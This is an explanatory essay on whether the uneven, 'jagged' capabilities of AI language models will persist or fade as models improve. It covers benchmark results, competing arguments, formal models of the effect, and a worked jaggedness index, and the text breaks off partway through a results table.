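# Is uneven AI capability temporary or lasting? The tests that could tell

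## What does it mean to call AI's unevenness temporary or lasting?

Jaggedness is unevenness in an AI model's abilities, judged against the pattern of human abilities. A jagged model does very well at some things people find hard and badly at others people find easy. The word mostly describes large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The transient view is that jaggedness belongs to a stage of AI development and will fade. The lasting view is that it will persist however capable AI becomes.

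*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) shows what the unevenness looks like at present. It tested 18 models from leading developers on 544 elementary questions. In one, the model has to look at a picture of coffee mugs and count those in the foreground with no steam rising from them. In another, it has to list the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Models from several developers got these wrong, in the same year that AI helped produce formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the motion of fluids. The best five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged only 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently over repeated attempts and close variants of the same question. These figures don't show how often an ordinary user meets such a mistake, because Kelly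 and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one of five earlier models had missed.

The gap is wider in *TuringSpace* (2026), a test of interactive CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to tell people from programs. People solved 94.1% of the tasks, taking about 33 seconds on each, while the best model, GPT-6 Astra, solved 74.1%. When solvers had to get three different instances of the same task right, people succeeded on 84.8% and GPT-6 Astra on 58.4%. The model did worst on tasks in which the scene changes over time, where it scored 52.0%.

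### Where the term came from

Researchers noticed that AI capability was uneven before anyone called it "jaggedness". In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out that high-level reasoning took a computer little work compared with low-level perception. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) traces the history from Moravec to GPT-3, which in 2020 handled complex language tasks but was unreliable at simple arithmetic.

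"Jagged" entered the discussion in September 2023 with *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a working paper by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues. It reports a randomized trial of 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group, some of whom worked with GPT-4. On tasks within the model's abilities, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more, worked 25% faster and produced work of 40% higher quality. On a task chosen to lie outside those abilities, they were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer. The "frontier" is the boundary between these two kinds of task, and it is jagged because tasks that look about equally difficult to a person can fall on opposite sides of it.

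AI researcher Andrej Karpathy posted the phrase "jagged intelligence" on X in July 2024, presenting it as his own coinage. His example was a model that could solve complex mathematical problems but got wrong whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who co-wrote the consultant study, replied three minutes later with a link to the paper, and Karpathy conceded that he might have come across it. O'Toole (2026) reconstructs the exchange in *Phrase*, a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list. The two usages differ slightly. Dell'Acqua and colleagues meant that AI gets different results on tasks that seem equally difficult, while Karpathy made the stronger claim that a model can do a hard task and fail an easy one. Mollick popularized the word in his newsletter, and by April 2025 he was writing of "Jagged AGI", in a passage that Willison (2025) quotes. AGI,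 artificial general intelligence, usually means a system with the breadth of human abilities; Mollick meant one that is superhuman in enough areas to matter but still unreliable in others.

### The vocabulary of testing

A frontier model is one of the most capable models available at a given date, so the group keeps changing. *An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 solved 10.6% of a set of simple visual tasks and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%. Both were frontier models then, and newer ones have since replaced them.

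A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks, called items, meant to measure one ability. GSM-8K, for instance, has more than eight thousand elementary-school word problems. The score is usually the share of items the model gets right. To call a score low, a researcher needs a human baseline, which is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks. In *An Exam for Active Observers*, that group was three people, who averaged 96.1%. This shows that the tasks are easy for some people, but not how well adults in general would do. Morris and colleagues distinguish a baseline of average adults from one of experts, and a model can score above the first and below the second.

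Some of a model's apparent weaknesses come from its harness, the software that controls its memory, tools and number of attempts during a test. In *The Shape of AI* (One Useful Thing, December 2025), Mollick describes how researchers used GPT-4.1 to reproduce and update twelve Cochrane reviews, which are exhaustive surveys of medical evidence, in two days instead of roughly twelve work-years. The system could not open supplementary files or email a study's authors to request unpublished data, so a person still had to handle those cases. A different harness might have let the same model do both. Kelly and colleagues limited their exam to single questions and answers to keep tools and harnesses from affecting the result.

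Finally, a targeted fix is training data, a tool or an instruction that a developer adds to remove a particular known failure. Mollick borrows the historian Thomas Hughes's term "reverse salient" for the one weak point that holds back a whole technical system and so attracts everybody's effort. He writes that mathematics improved rapidly once it had become an obvious barrier. A gap that closes after a developer has worked on it is poor evidence that gaps close by themselves as models improve. A gap can also close on a benchmark by accident, when the benchmark's items end up in the training data.

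### Why it might last

The fullest case for expecting jaggedness to continue is a talk of October 2025 by Helen Toner, in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*. Toner works at a policy research centre at Georgetown University, and she gave the talk to an audience that mostly expected very powerful AI soon. Her claim has a "maybe" in it: AI may keep getting better and may also keep being bad at important things. She gives several reasons:

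- Developers can train a model hard on any task whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and code. No such signal exists for business strategy, or for working out which summer camps three children should attend.
- A code base is text, and a user can paste it into a model. A colleague of Toner's manages grant money through several awkward university portals, with guidance documents that are partly out of date, and needs to know whom to ring for an exception. Very little of that fits in a prompt.
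- A scientist using AI has nobody trying to make it fail, whereas a military user has an enemy with every incentive to do so.
- Some work is physical, or depends on physical experience even when it looks like desk work. Toner doubts that a model could match the advice of a chemist with decades of tinkering in a laboratory, even over a video call.

Most of these reasons concern the setting in which a model works, and a more capable model does not automatically change that setting. They also describe weaknesses that a benchmark of short questions would probably miss.

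The point about checkable answers has the widest support. In *2025 LLM Year in Review* (2026), Karpathy writes that evolution shaped human brains for the survival of a tribe in the jungle, while developers train LLMs to imitate text, collect rewards in mathematical puzzles and win users' approval. He would expect LLMs' abilities to "spike" near whatever the training can verify, and their pattern of abilities to keep differing from ours as long as the pressures differ.

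Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, sees a deeper cause in how LLMs learn. She argues in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* that their strange failures "have not gone away as these systems have progressed". For example, models stumble when a school arithmetic problem contains an irrelevant detail. LLMs first learn by predicting the next word of a text, while people seek information actively and test their ideas by intervening in the world. Mitchell thinks this difference shows in how poorly LLMs carry a skill from one problem to a similar one. She quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said in 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called the problem fundamental. Her argument is only about LLMs, so it leaves open that another kind of system, or an LLM trained very differently, would be less jagged.

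A small experiment in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) gives this idea some support. Its networks learned a task that depended on a simpler calculation. Their predictions were almost perfect on ordinary inputs, but on inputs constructed to expose weak spots, their probabilities were off by as much as 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1. The networks had learned the underlying calculation only unevenly, which explained part of their failures in the task itself. So a system can score very well on average without having properly learned what the task depends on. It is much harder to check whether this happens in a frontier model, because nobody knows in advance which steps such a model needs.

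Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind most flatly state the view that unevenness will last: "The capability frontier is, and will likely remain, jagged." Their evidence is weaker than this wording suggests. They call jaggedness a structural property of current designs and cite findings that abilities appear unpredictably as models grow, but they also note that other researchers attribute those findings to the choice of metric. The paper mainly proposes a way to measure jaggedness, with forecasting a secondary concern.

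### Why it might fade

Mollick also expects jaggedness to last. In December 2025 he answered the writer Tomas Pueyo, who had posted a drawing on X. As The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Shape of Artificial Intelligence* describes it, a blue circle stands for everything people can do, and a small, irregular pink blob inside it stands for AI. The blob grows from frame to frame, pushes spikes out past the circle, and eventually covers the circle and far more. The argument is that human ability is roughly fixed and AI ability is growing fast, so even the model's weakest skill should eventually pass ours. Mollick replies that some gaps may not close on that schedule. For example, LLMs do not permanently remember what they learn on the job. If that proves harder to solve than developers expect, a model could be superhuman in many areas and still unable to do much ordinary work.

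A different argument relies on AI improving itself. Morris and colleagues concede, in a passage on alternative views, that a sufficiently advanced system might direct its own learning to catch up in any skill where it lagged. Toner reports a version she often hears, in which everything AI is bad at gets fixed once AI can do AI research. She sees a related argument in a chart from Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness*, which labels GPT-2 a preschooler and GPT-4 a smart high-schooler and extends the line to an automated researcher. She says the people who make these arguments might be right. The weakness of the argument is that a system needs some signal that it has improved at a skill, and the skills that lag may be exactly those for which no good signal exists.

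*On Jaggedness* (Coey, 2026) takes up the common explanation that evolution equipped people for some tasks and left machines to excel at others. If that were a lasting barrier, Coey reasons, AI should have stayed poor at what evolution rewarded, yet it has steadily caught up in recognizing faces, producing language and judging what other people think. Developers also have a strong motive to keep closing such gaps. *The Turing Valley* (Ide and Talamàs, 2026) describes them as increasingly trying to eliminate jaggedness by pursuing AGI that performs consistently well across domains. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has said that simple mistakes in school mathematics and counting "shouldn't be possible for a true AGI system", as Analytics India Magazine reported. That makes consistency part of the definition of AGI, so this sort of jaggedness would end if AGI arrived, but the definition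 is no evidence that it will.

### Spread, and falling below the human level

Pueyo may not actually disagree with Morris and colleagues, because "jagged" can mean two things. It can mean that a model's best and worst skills are far apart, or that its worst skill is below the human level.

Suppose the average person scores 0 on each of three skills, and a model scores −1, 2 and 5. The spread from worst to best is 6 points, and the model is worse than the average person on one skill. If a new version improves by 3 points on each skill, it scores 2, 5 and 8. It now beats the average person on all three, but the spread is still 6. A model that scored −1 on every skill would have no spread, yet it would be worse than the average person on all of them. The jaggedness index defined by Morris and colleagues, a standard deviation of scores relative to a human baseline, measures only spread, so it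 would be zero for that last model.

Morris and colleagues' worked example includes real scores from two Gemini models. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles on which people average 64.2%. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 75%. Both models were far above the human average on a mathematics contest. The newer model therefore beat the human average on both tests, but it remained uneven because its lead was much larger in mathematics than in visual puzzles after adjusting for how much people's scores vary. Two tests are too few to describe a model, and Morris and colleagues offer them only as an illustration.

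Pueyo's drawing is about the human level. As Mollick paraphrases it, the AI may still be relatively bad at some things, but this stops mattering once it is better than any person at them. The Algorithmic Bridge attributes a stronger claim about spread to the same drawing, that the gaps between the spikes fill in. Mollick's reply is again about the human level, since he thinks AI may never fully overlap with what people can do. The data scientist Colin Fraser redrew Pueyo's blob as a star whose points lengthen while the valleys between them stay inside the human circle, which shows both a growing spread and a lasting shortfall. Morris and colleagues expect chiefly the spread to last. Toner says that continued jaggedness is compatible with AI that eventually beats people at most or all things, so she and Pueyo could both be right.

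Which meaning matters depends on the purpose. For someone asking whether a job still needs a person, the human level matters most. Coey warns against watching only that level. If a model's skills vary widely, its other skills will be far beyond the human level by the time its worst skill reaches it, so the worst skill is a late signal of how capable the model has become.

Fraser made one more correction to the drawing, replacing the human circle with a star as well. People are uneven too, for example good at reading faces and poor at probability. Morris and colleagues define jaggedness as distance from the human pattern, so a model with the same strengths and weaknesses as people counts as smooth, even if it finds some things much harder than others.

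Calling the unevenness "temporary" also leaves open how long it will last. Toner, who studied chemical engineering, compares AI progress to hot and cold fluid mixing in a box. The temperature eventually evens out, but for a long while the box is full of swirls and hot spots, and during that time the end state matters little to anything inside. She is interested in the next five, ten or twenty years. Someone could agree with her about that whole period and still think the unevenness will eventually disappear.

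## What does each view predict, and which predictions differ?

### Four possible futures

The model in the earlier example scores −1, 2 and 5 on three skills, and the average person scores 0 on each. Toner describes three ways such a profile could change. The spikes could get longer, all the skills could improve evenly, or the hollows could fill in. A fourth possibility, which she does not list, is turnover, in which models overcome their known weaknesses but people keep finding new ones. Which view each change would support can depend on what "jagged" means.

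| What happens | Example of later scores | If "jagged" means a wide spread | If "jagged" means below the human level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch-up: the weak skills improve most | 7, 7, 8 | Transient | Transient |
| Parallel rise: all skills improve equally | 2, 5, 8 | Lasting | Transient |
| Turnover: old weaknesses close and new ones appear | 7, 7, 8, and −1 on a skill nobody had tested | Lasting | Lasting |
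| Stagnation: the weakest skill stays where it was | −1, 5, 8 | Lasting | Lasting |

Catch-up and turnover produce the same scores on the three original skills, so researchers can't distinguish them with a fixed benchmark and have to look for new failures. Turnover is also a matter of degree. If the new failures get rarer and more obscure with each model, turnover gradually becomes catch-up.

*Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* is the transcript of an April 2025 debate between Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at the funder Open Philanthropy, and the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan. Narayanan asked where any smoothing would come from, since training on problems with clear answers seemed to be making models more jagged. Cotra replied that it "might happen all at once". She thought models were still below human level at noticing their own mistakes and learning from few examples,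 and that fixing those two weaknesses could fix many others. If she is right, models will look as jagged as ever until shortly before the change, so a flat trend today is only weak evidence against her.

### What each test should find

Narayanan also suggested a way to compare worldviews that are too vague for a single yes-or-no forecast. Each side says what its worldview implies for a range of indicators, and then people gather data and judge which side did better. The table below applies this approach to six tests. In the table, a scaling slope is how much a skill improves for a given increase in time, training compute or general capability. A deficit factor is one underlying weakness that explains failures on many items. A model family is the series of models from one developer, such as GPT or Claude, and a generation is one major release within it.

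| Test | Expected if jaggedness is transient | Expected if jaggedness is lasting | Would fit both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread: does the jaggedness index fall over time? | It falls, on new tasks as well as old ones | It stays level or rises | It falls only on tests where the strong skills are already near the maximum score |
| Slopes: do weak skills improve faster than strong ones? | Weak skills have steeper slopes | Weak skills have equal or flatter slopes | Every skill improves |
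| Clustering: do failures share causes? | A few deficit factors explain most failures, and they shrink | Failures have many unrelated causes, or one deep cause that does not shrink | A few deficit factors explain most failures, but nobody knows whether they are shrinking |
| Closure speed: how soon do new models pass items that older ones failed? | Within a generation or two, without a targeted fix | Slowly, or only after a targeted fix | Quickly, but after developers had seen the items |
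| Cost of finding failures: how much searching does a new one take? | More with each generation | About the same with each generation | More for familiar kinds of trick, when nobody has tried other kinds |
| Closure across families: do all developers' models lose the same gaps? | Yes, at a similar level of general capability | No, only the models whose developers worked on a gap | Yes, after every developer trained for the same benchmark |

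The rows on spread and slopes use "jagged" to mean spread. Equal slopes would not refute Pueyo, whose drawing is about the human level.

Whether failures cluster is the least useful test for separating the views. Cotra's hope for a sudden smoothing depends on failures having a few shared causes. But Mitchell, who expects the strange failures of LLMs to continue, also traces them to one cause, the way these models learn. If failures do cluster, a single advance could remove many of them, but we still wouldn't know whether anyone is close to making it. Scattered failures would be more informative, because they would count against Cotra's version of the transient view.

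### How much a result should count

A result can be just what a view predicts and still be poor evidence for it. What matters is the likelihood ratio, the probability of the result if one view is right divided by its probability if the other is right. Bayes' rule says how far the result should change somebody's mind:

odds after = odds before × P(result if transient) / P(result if lasting)

Suppose somebody thinks the two views are equally likely, then learns that every skill on a benchmark has improved. Say this result had a probability of 0.7 if jaggedness is transient and 0.5 if it is lasting. The ratio is 1.4, so the odds in favor of the transient view rise from even to only 1.4 to 1, a probability of 58%. If the result had a probability of only 0.1 under the lasting view, the ratio would be 7 and the probability of the transient view would rise to 88%. The result is stronger evidence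 in the second case because it was less likely under the lasting view, although its probability under the transient view was the same.

Weak results can add up if they are independent. Seven of them, each with a ratio of 1.4, would bring the odds to about 10.5 to 1. But the tests in the table often share data. A researcher might calculate both the spread and the slopes from one set of scores. If the weak skills gained on the strong ones, the spread usually narrowed too, by arithmetic alone, so multiplying 1.4 by 1.4 to get 1.96 would count one fact twice.

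The second factor should be the likelihood ratio of the slopes result given the spread result. If the spread result makes the slopes result almost certain under either view, that factor is close to 1 and the odds stay at about 1.4 to 1. Six independent tests with ratios of 1.4 would give odds of 7.5 to 1, but if all six described the same scores in different ways, the odds would still be 1.4 to 1. Most real cases fall in between. Even tests with different items may use the same few models, so one new training method or harness change could affect several results together.

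### Gans's model: gaps between known points

Economist Joshua Gans offers a mathematical reason why growth might leave some unevenness in place. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, arranges tasks along a line so that similar tasks are close together. The correct answer varies along the line as a Brownian motion, a random path so jittery that a small step can change the answer a lot. The AI knows the answer at certain points, which are scattered at random with an average density λ. Between two known points it estimates the answer by drawing a straight line from one to the other. Its expected squared error at a task is

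(distance to the left point × distance to the right point) / length of the gap

The error is zero at each end of a gap and largest in the middle, and its average over the gap is one sixth of the gap's length.

Gans compares the known points to the pylons of a bridge. If the bridge alternates between spans of 2 metres and 8 metres, the average span is 5 metres. But a person crossing it spends 80% of the walk on the long spans, so the span they are on averages 6.8 metres. In the same way, a randomly chosen task is more likely to fall in a long gap than a short one. The average gap has length 1/λ, but the gap containing a randomly chosen task has an average length of 2/λ. Users therefore meet more errors than you would expect from a benchmark that weights every gap equally.

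A larger model has a higher λ. Gans proves that adding known points never increases the expected error on any task. He also proves that the standard deviation of the gap lengths, divided by their mean, stays at exactly 1 no matter how dense the points become. If the number of pylons doubles, the spans shrink to 1 and 4 metres, but the walker still spends 80% of the time on the longer ones.

This supports the lasting view only for relative spread. Suppose a user can accept errors up to some fixed size. Gans shows that a gap contains no unacceptable errors if its length is at most four times that size. His formulas imply that gaps longer than this disappear quickly as the density rises. If 62% of tasks start out in such gaps, doubling the density reduces the share to 25%, a second doubling to 3%, and a third to 0.03%. If the fixed standard is human performance, the AI ends up meeting it almost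 everywhere. The absolute difference between its good and bad regions also shrinks, since all the errors approach zero. A jaggedness index built on absolute differences could therefore fall while Gans's ratio stayed the same.

The constant ratio follows directly from one assumption, that the known points fall at random with the same average density everywhere. It is a property of that kind of randomness and not a discovery about AI. Different assumptions lead to different futures:

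- If the density varies from region to region, as Gans thinks it does in practice, some regions stay hard even for a very large model. If a region gains no new points at all, the result there is stagnation.
- If developers choose where to add knowledge, they can make the spacing more even, and the ratio falls towards 0. Adding a point in the middle of a gap reduces the average error in proportion to the square of the gap's length, so the longest gaps are the best place to work. Gans also finds that evening out the gaps becomes more valuable, relative to adding points everywhere, as the model grows.
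- If the AI can spend extra computation on a hard question, this can cap its error in the longest gaps while changing little in the short ones.

The last two possibilities favour the transient view. A developer guided by benchmark scores may still neglect the longest gaps, because a benchmark that weights all gaps equally gives the same reward for a new point wherever it is added.

Other assumptions are less realistic. Gans's AI always makes the best estimate its knowledge allows, and growth never makes it worse at anything. A real model can fail on a question very similar to one it answers correctly, and an update can break something that used to work. Gans says he chose Brownian motion to keep the mathematics manageable, not because he thinks it describes the world.

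### Shu and Wei's model: a limited budget of updates

*Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation* (Shu and Wei, May 2026) proposes that uneven capability arises from training. Training changes an AI model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in many small steps. Each step changes them in the direction that most reduces the model's errors on its training objective, so it improves a skill only if that skill benefits from the same change. The paper treats these steps as a limited resource that the skills share. If the objective mostly rewards predicting the next word, a skill such as long-term planning may get a small share and improve slowly.

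Shu and Wei measure jaggedness as the variance of the skills' gains:

J = (1/m) Σ (Gᵢ − Ḡ)²

Here m is the number of skills, Gᵢ is how much skill i improves during training, and Ḡ is the average improvement. They make five predictions that researchers could test:

- If a few skills receive most of the updates early in training, the gains will be uneven later. This should predict jaggedness better than the number of parameters does.
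- Scaling up a model with a narrow objective will improve its performance broadly but leave some jaggedness that does not go away.
- Adding an explicit objective for a neglected skill will speed up its development.
- Penalizing the concentration of updates will make the gains more even, possibly at some cost to the strongest skills.
- Rebalancing will be cheaper when training one skill also helps others.

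Testing the first of these requires access to the training process, which outsiders rarely have for a frontier model. Morris and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers may increase jaggedness, and that more or different data in the first stage of training may reduce it. Scores alone could help to check these two related possibilities.

Shu and Wei conclude more than their mathematics supports. J describes the skills' gains, not their final levels. Suppose the model with scores of −1, 2 and 5 gains 8, 5 and 2 points. It now scores 7 on every skill, so its unevenness has disappeared, yet J is 6. If it had instead gained 3 points on each skill, J would be 0 and the original spread would remain. J also has no human baseline, so it cannot show whether a skill has passed the human level.

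The theorem that links unequal updates to unequal gains also fails in general. Its proof relies on a minimum gain per unit of update, but that does not guarantee a minimum difference between skills. Suppose one skill receives one unit early in training, when a unit is worth two points, and another receives two units later, when a unit is worth one point. Both skills gain two points despite the unequal updates. The theorem holds, apart from small errors, if a unit of update always brings the same gain.

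Two further assumptions limit what the model can predict about successive generations. The trade-off between skills assumes a fixed budget, but developers have repeatedly increased the budget. A skill with a small share of a much larger budget can still improve a lot, and might pass the human level. Shu and Wei's main results also assume that no training step makes any skill worse, which rules out the interference between skills that they discuss elsewhere as a source of jaggedness.

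The more modest claim that a skill improves slowly if training gives it little attention remains plausible. Gans's model leads to a similar conclusion about knowledge. In both models, unevenness can persist if developers just do more of the same and can shrink if they work on the weak spots. So a gap that closes after a targeted fix is consistent with both models and both views. A gap that closes without one is better evidence of what growth does by itself.

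### Predictions with dates

The clearest prediction settled so far is about image generators. In 2022, OpenAI's DALL-E 2 could not follow complicated instructions, such as drawing a red sphere on a blue cube with a yellow pyramid to the right. The blogger Scott Alexander expected such problems "to go away with a few months of future research", a remark he repeats in *My Bet*. A commenter called Vitor disagreed, saying that truly solving the issue "seems AI-complete to me", meaning about as hard as building human-level AI. They bet $100 on whether an image model would get at least three of five difficult prompts right by June 2025.

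In *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, Alexander claimed victory in September 2022 with pictures from Google's Imagen, but an independent evaluation found that they fell short. That December, the forecasting site Metaculus opened the question *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022). Forecasters put the chance at 90%, but no model won that year. DALL-E 3 and Midjourney also fell short in January 2024. About a year later, *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* reported that Google's newer model got four of the five prompts right. *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (Alexander, 2025) reported that ChatGPT 4o won the bet in June 2025. The transient side won, although the improvement took years rather than the few months Alexander first expected.

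The two sides still disagree about what the result means. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of current AI methods, accepts in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* (2025) that Alexander won on the specific terms, but denies that AI has mastered compositionality, the ability to understand or build a whole from its parts. They had a similar argument about text in 2022. Alexander's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* pointed out that later GPT models had quickly overcome most of the flaws on Marcus's lists. Marcus agreed that a newer model was more likely to get any given example right, but thought the underlying problem remained. In effect, Alexander sees catch-up where Marcus sees turnover, and five prompts from 2022 could not show which of them was right, because both would expect a much better model to handle old examples. New prompts, written in 2025 to be difficult for ChatGPT 4o,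 would have been a better test.

A more ambitious forecast uses the scoring system in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). The paper divides human cognition into ten equally weighted areas, such as reasoning, memory and visual processing, and defines AGI as matching a well-educated adult across them. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, and both scored zero on storing new long-term memories. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025), Khoja and Hiscott argue that ordinary research and engineering can probably close every large gap except that one, which needs a breakthrough. Adam Khoja, who also worked on the definition, gives a 50% chance that a company will release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a later note to the essay, he writes that newer models have made him more confident.

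This is a good test of the transient view in the human-level sense. To score above 95%, a model must lose fewer than five of the hundred points across all ten areas, so it could not score zero for memory. The score would show little about spread, since a model could match an educated adult at memory while being far better than any person at mathematics.

Other forecasts are harder to use. Khoja and Hiscott mention a September 2025 forecast by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that AI would surpass Nobel laureates in many fields by the end of 2026 or 2027. A very jagged model could fulfil that prediction, because it concerns only the strongest skills. *2025 in AI predictions* includes a forecast that "AGI is coming in 2026, more likely than not", which has a date but no agreed test.

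People who expect jaggedness to last have offered fewer deadlines. Neither Toner nor Morris and colleagues set one, but one sceptic's essay is titled *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*. It discusses ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles, as a "low bar" that AI should clear on the way to AGI. If failing the test is evidence that AGI is far away, passing it must be at least some evidence that AGI is closer, even if the test was never meant to identify AGI.

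Narayanan doubts that AI will transform the world quickly, but he has named something that would change his mind. Cotra asked him to imagine a general-purpose assistant, available by 2025 or 2026, that worked out of the box, could send emails and book flights, and was good enough that he would want to use it. He said this would be "a big shift", because such an assistant would have to overcome about half a dozen barriers in a year or two, including unreliability, missing context and attacks through hidden instructions. Neither said how often the assistant could fail and still count, so people can disagree about whether the agents of late 2026 meet his condition.

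## Is the spread of scores within a model shrinking?

The published evidence is mixed. In *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026) gave nine tests to six Gemini models. The gap between a model's best and worst scores fell from 67 percentage points in the oldest model to 20 in the newest. But on the ten abilities in *A Definition of AGI*, GPT-5's scores were slightly further apart than GPT-4's. The two studies measured different skills on different scales, and those choices affect whether the spread appears to shrink.

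### How to calculate the jaggedness index

Morris and colleagues give a method with four steps:

1. Choose the skills. The list can come from psychology (memory, reasoning), from practical work (writing, coding) or from records of what people use AI for. Psychological theories offer ten to twenty broad abilities, while ESCO, the European Commission's catalogue of occupational skills, has about 14,000. A short list can hide a weakness inside an average, and a long one is hard to take in.
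2. Choose a human baseline. For each task, the method needs the group's average score, μ, and the standard deviation of their scores, σ, which describes how much they differ from one another.
3. Convert each of the model's scores, x, to a z-score, the number of human standard deviations between the model and the human average. If people average 60 on a test and σ is 10, a model that scores 75 has a z-score of 1.5.
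4. Take the standard deviation of the z-scores.

A model can be so far above people on one task that this task swamps the rest, so Morris and colleagues clip each z-score at a limit C, for example 3:

z′ᵢ = max(−C, min(C, (xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ))

With N tasks and an average clipped score of z̄′, the jaggedness index is

J = √[ (1/N) Σ (z′ᵢ − z̄′)² ]

This is a different J from Shu and Wei's, and it ranges from 0 to C. The change from one model generation to the next is

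ΔJₜ = Jₜ − Jₜ₋₁

A negative change means that the newer model is smoother.

Clipping can make J fall even when the gaps between a model's skills stay the same. If the scores of −1, 2 and 5 in the earlier example are z-scores and every skill improves by 3, the new scores are 2, 5 and 8. Without clipping, the standard deviation is 2.45 both times. With a limit of 3, the scores count as −1, 2 and 3 before the improvement and as 2, 3 and 3 after it, so J falls from 1.70 to 0.47. Once every skill is above the limit, J is 0 however much the skills still differ. A falling J may therefore mean only that the weak skills have risen well past the human average, which concerns the other sense of "jagged".

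Morris and colleagues call the limit "somewhat arbitrary". They suggest tying it to a human milestone, such as the 99th percentile (a z-score of 2.3) or the 99.9th (3.1). They also mention using a measure built on medians, which outliers affect less.

### The worked example

Morris and colleagues' example of two Gemini models uses AIME 2025, a mathematics contest with 15 questions, and ARC-AGI-1, a visual test.

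| | Human average | Human σ | Gemini 2.5 Pro | z-score | Gemini 3 Pro | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (AIME 2025) | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 1.99 | 14.25 | 2.29 |
| Visual reasoning (ARC-AGI-1) | 64.2% | 22.8 | 41% | −1.02 | 75% | 0.47 |
| Average z-score | | | | 0.49 | | 1.38 |
| Jaggedness index J | | | | 1.50 | | 0.91 |

For the older model, the mathematics z-score is (13.20 − 6.24) / 3.5 = 1.99, and the visual one is (41 − 64.2) / 22.8 = −1.02. With only two tasks, J is half the distance between the z-scores, which is 1.50. For the newer model, J is 0.91, so ΔJ is about −0.6. J fell because visual reasoning improved by about 1.5 human standard deviations and mathematics by only 0.3. But mathematics had little room to improve, since a perfect score of 15 would have a z-score of only 2.50.

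The two baselines also come from different groups of people. The mathematics baseline comes from contestants, whom Morris and colleagues treat as experts, and the visual baseline comes from the general population. If the models were compared with ordinary adults in mathematics, both would probably reach the limit of 3. J would then still fall, from 2.01 for the older model to 1.26 for the newer one, but both values would be at least a third higher than with the contestant baseline.

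The fall in J does not establish a trend, because replacing one of the two tests might reverse it. Morris and colleagues leave measuring real models to future research.

### Six models take an intelligence test

Galatzer-Levy and colleagues, most of them at Google, tested models on the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, which was designed for people. It has norms from a large human sample, which solves the problem of mismatched baselines. They turned its questions into text or image prompts, and clinical psychologists marked the answers. They left out the tasks that require drawing or handling objects, so the models have no score for processing speed. On the remaining three scales, people average 100 with a standard deviation of 15. The last column below shows J, calculated from the published scores with a limit of 3.

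| Model | Verbal comprehension | Working memory | Perceptual reasoning | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 136 | 150 | 50 | 2.70 |
| GPT-4o | 141 | 150 | 58 | 2.67 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 114 | 139 | 50 | 2.35 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 141 | 145 | 50 | 2.77 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 138 | 150 | 52 | 2.73 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 145 | 145 | 81 | 2.01 |

With three scales and a limit of 3, the highest possible J is 2.83, so most of these models were almost as jagged as the index allows. Five of the six scored below the first percentile of people in perceptual reasoning and above the 99th in working memory.

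Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the exception. It reached the 10th percentile in perceptual reasoning, mainly because it matched an average person on puzzles about balancing weights and reached the 25th percentile on completing patterns. It was as bad as the other five at finding what is missing from a picture. Gemini 1.5 Flash also has a fairly low J, but because a vocabulary score at only the 9th percentile pulled down one of its strengths. A lower J can mean that a model has better weak skills or worse strong ones, so J is best read alongside the average.

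These models are now old, and the test could not have measured changes in their successors for long because several scores were already at the top or bottom of the scale.

### Nine tests for six Gemini models

Galatzer-Levy and colleagues therefore wrote a harder set of tests, the AIQ Benchmark, with 428 items in nine subtests. In the vocabulary items, the model has to define words, with an emphasis on rare ones. The algebra items give examples of balanced scales, such as three yellow triangles against three purple crosses, and the model has to work out what would balance another scale. One version describes the scales in words and the other shows them in a picture.

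In four working-memory subtests, the model must recognize a string of characters when it is repeated, reversed or sorted. The longest strings have 1,600 characters, compared with eight or nine in the human test. Pattern completion resembles the puzzles in ordinary intelligence tests. For anomaly detection, the researchers generated pictures with an image model, erased something essential from each, and asked what was missing.

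The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The last two rows are calculated from the nine scores above them.

| Subtest (items) | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.0 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary (184) | 95.7 | 96.7 | 98.4 | 97.8 | 98.4 | 99.5 |
| Algebra in words (39) | 46.2 | 61.5 | 87.2 | 89.7 | 94.9 | 97.4 |
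| Repeating numbers (18) | 66.7 | 72.2 | 94.4 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Reversing numbers (18) | 38.9 | 55.6 | 66.7 | 88.9 | 100 | 100 |
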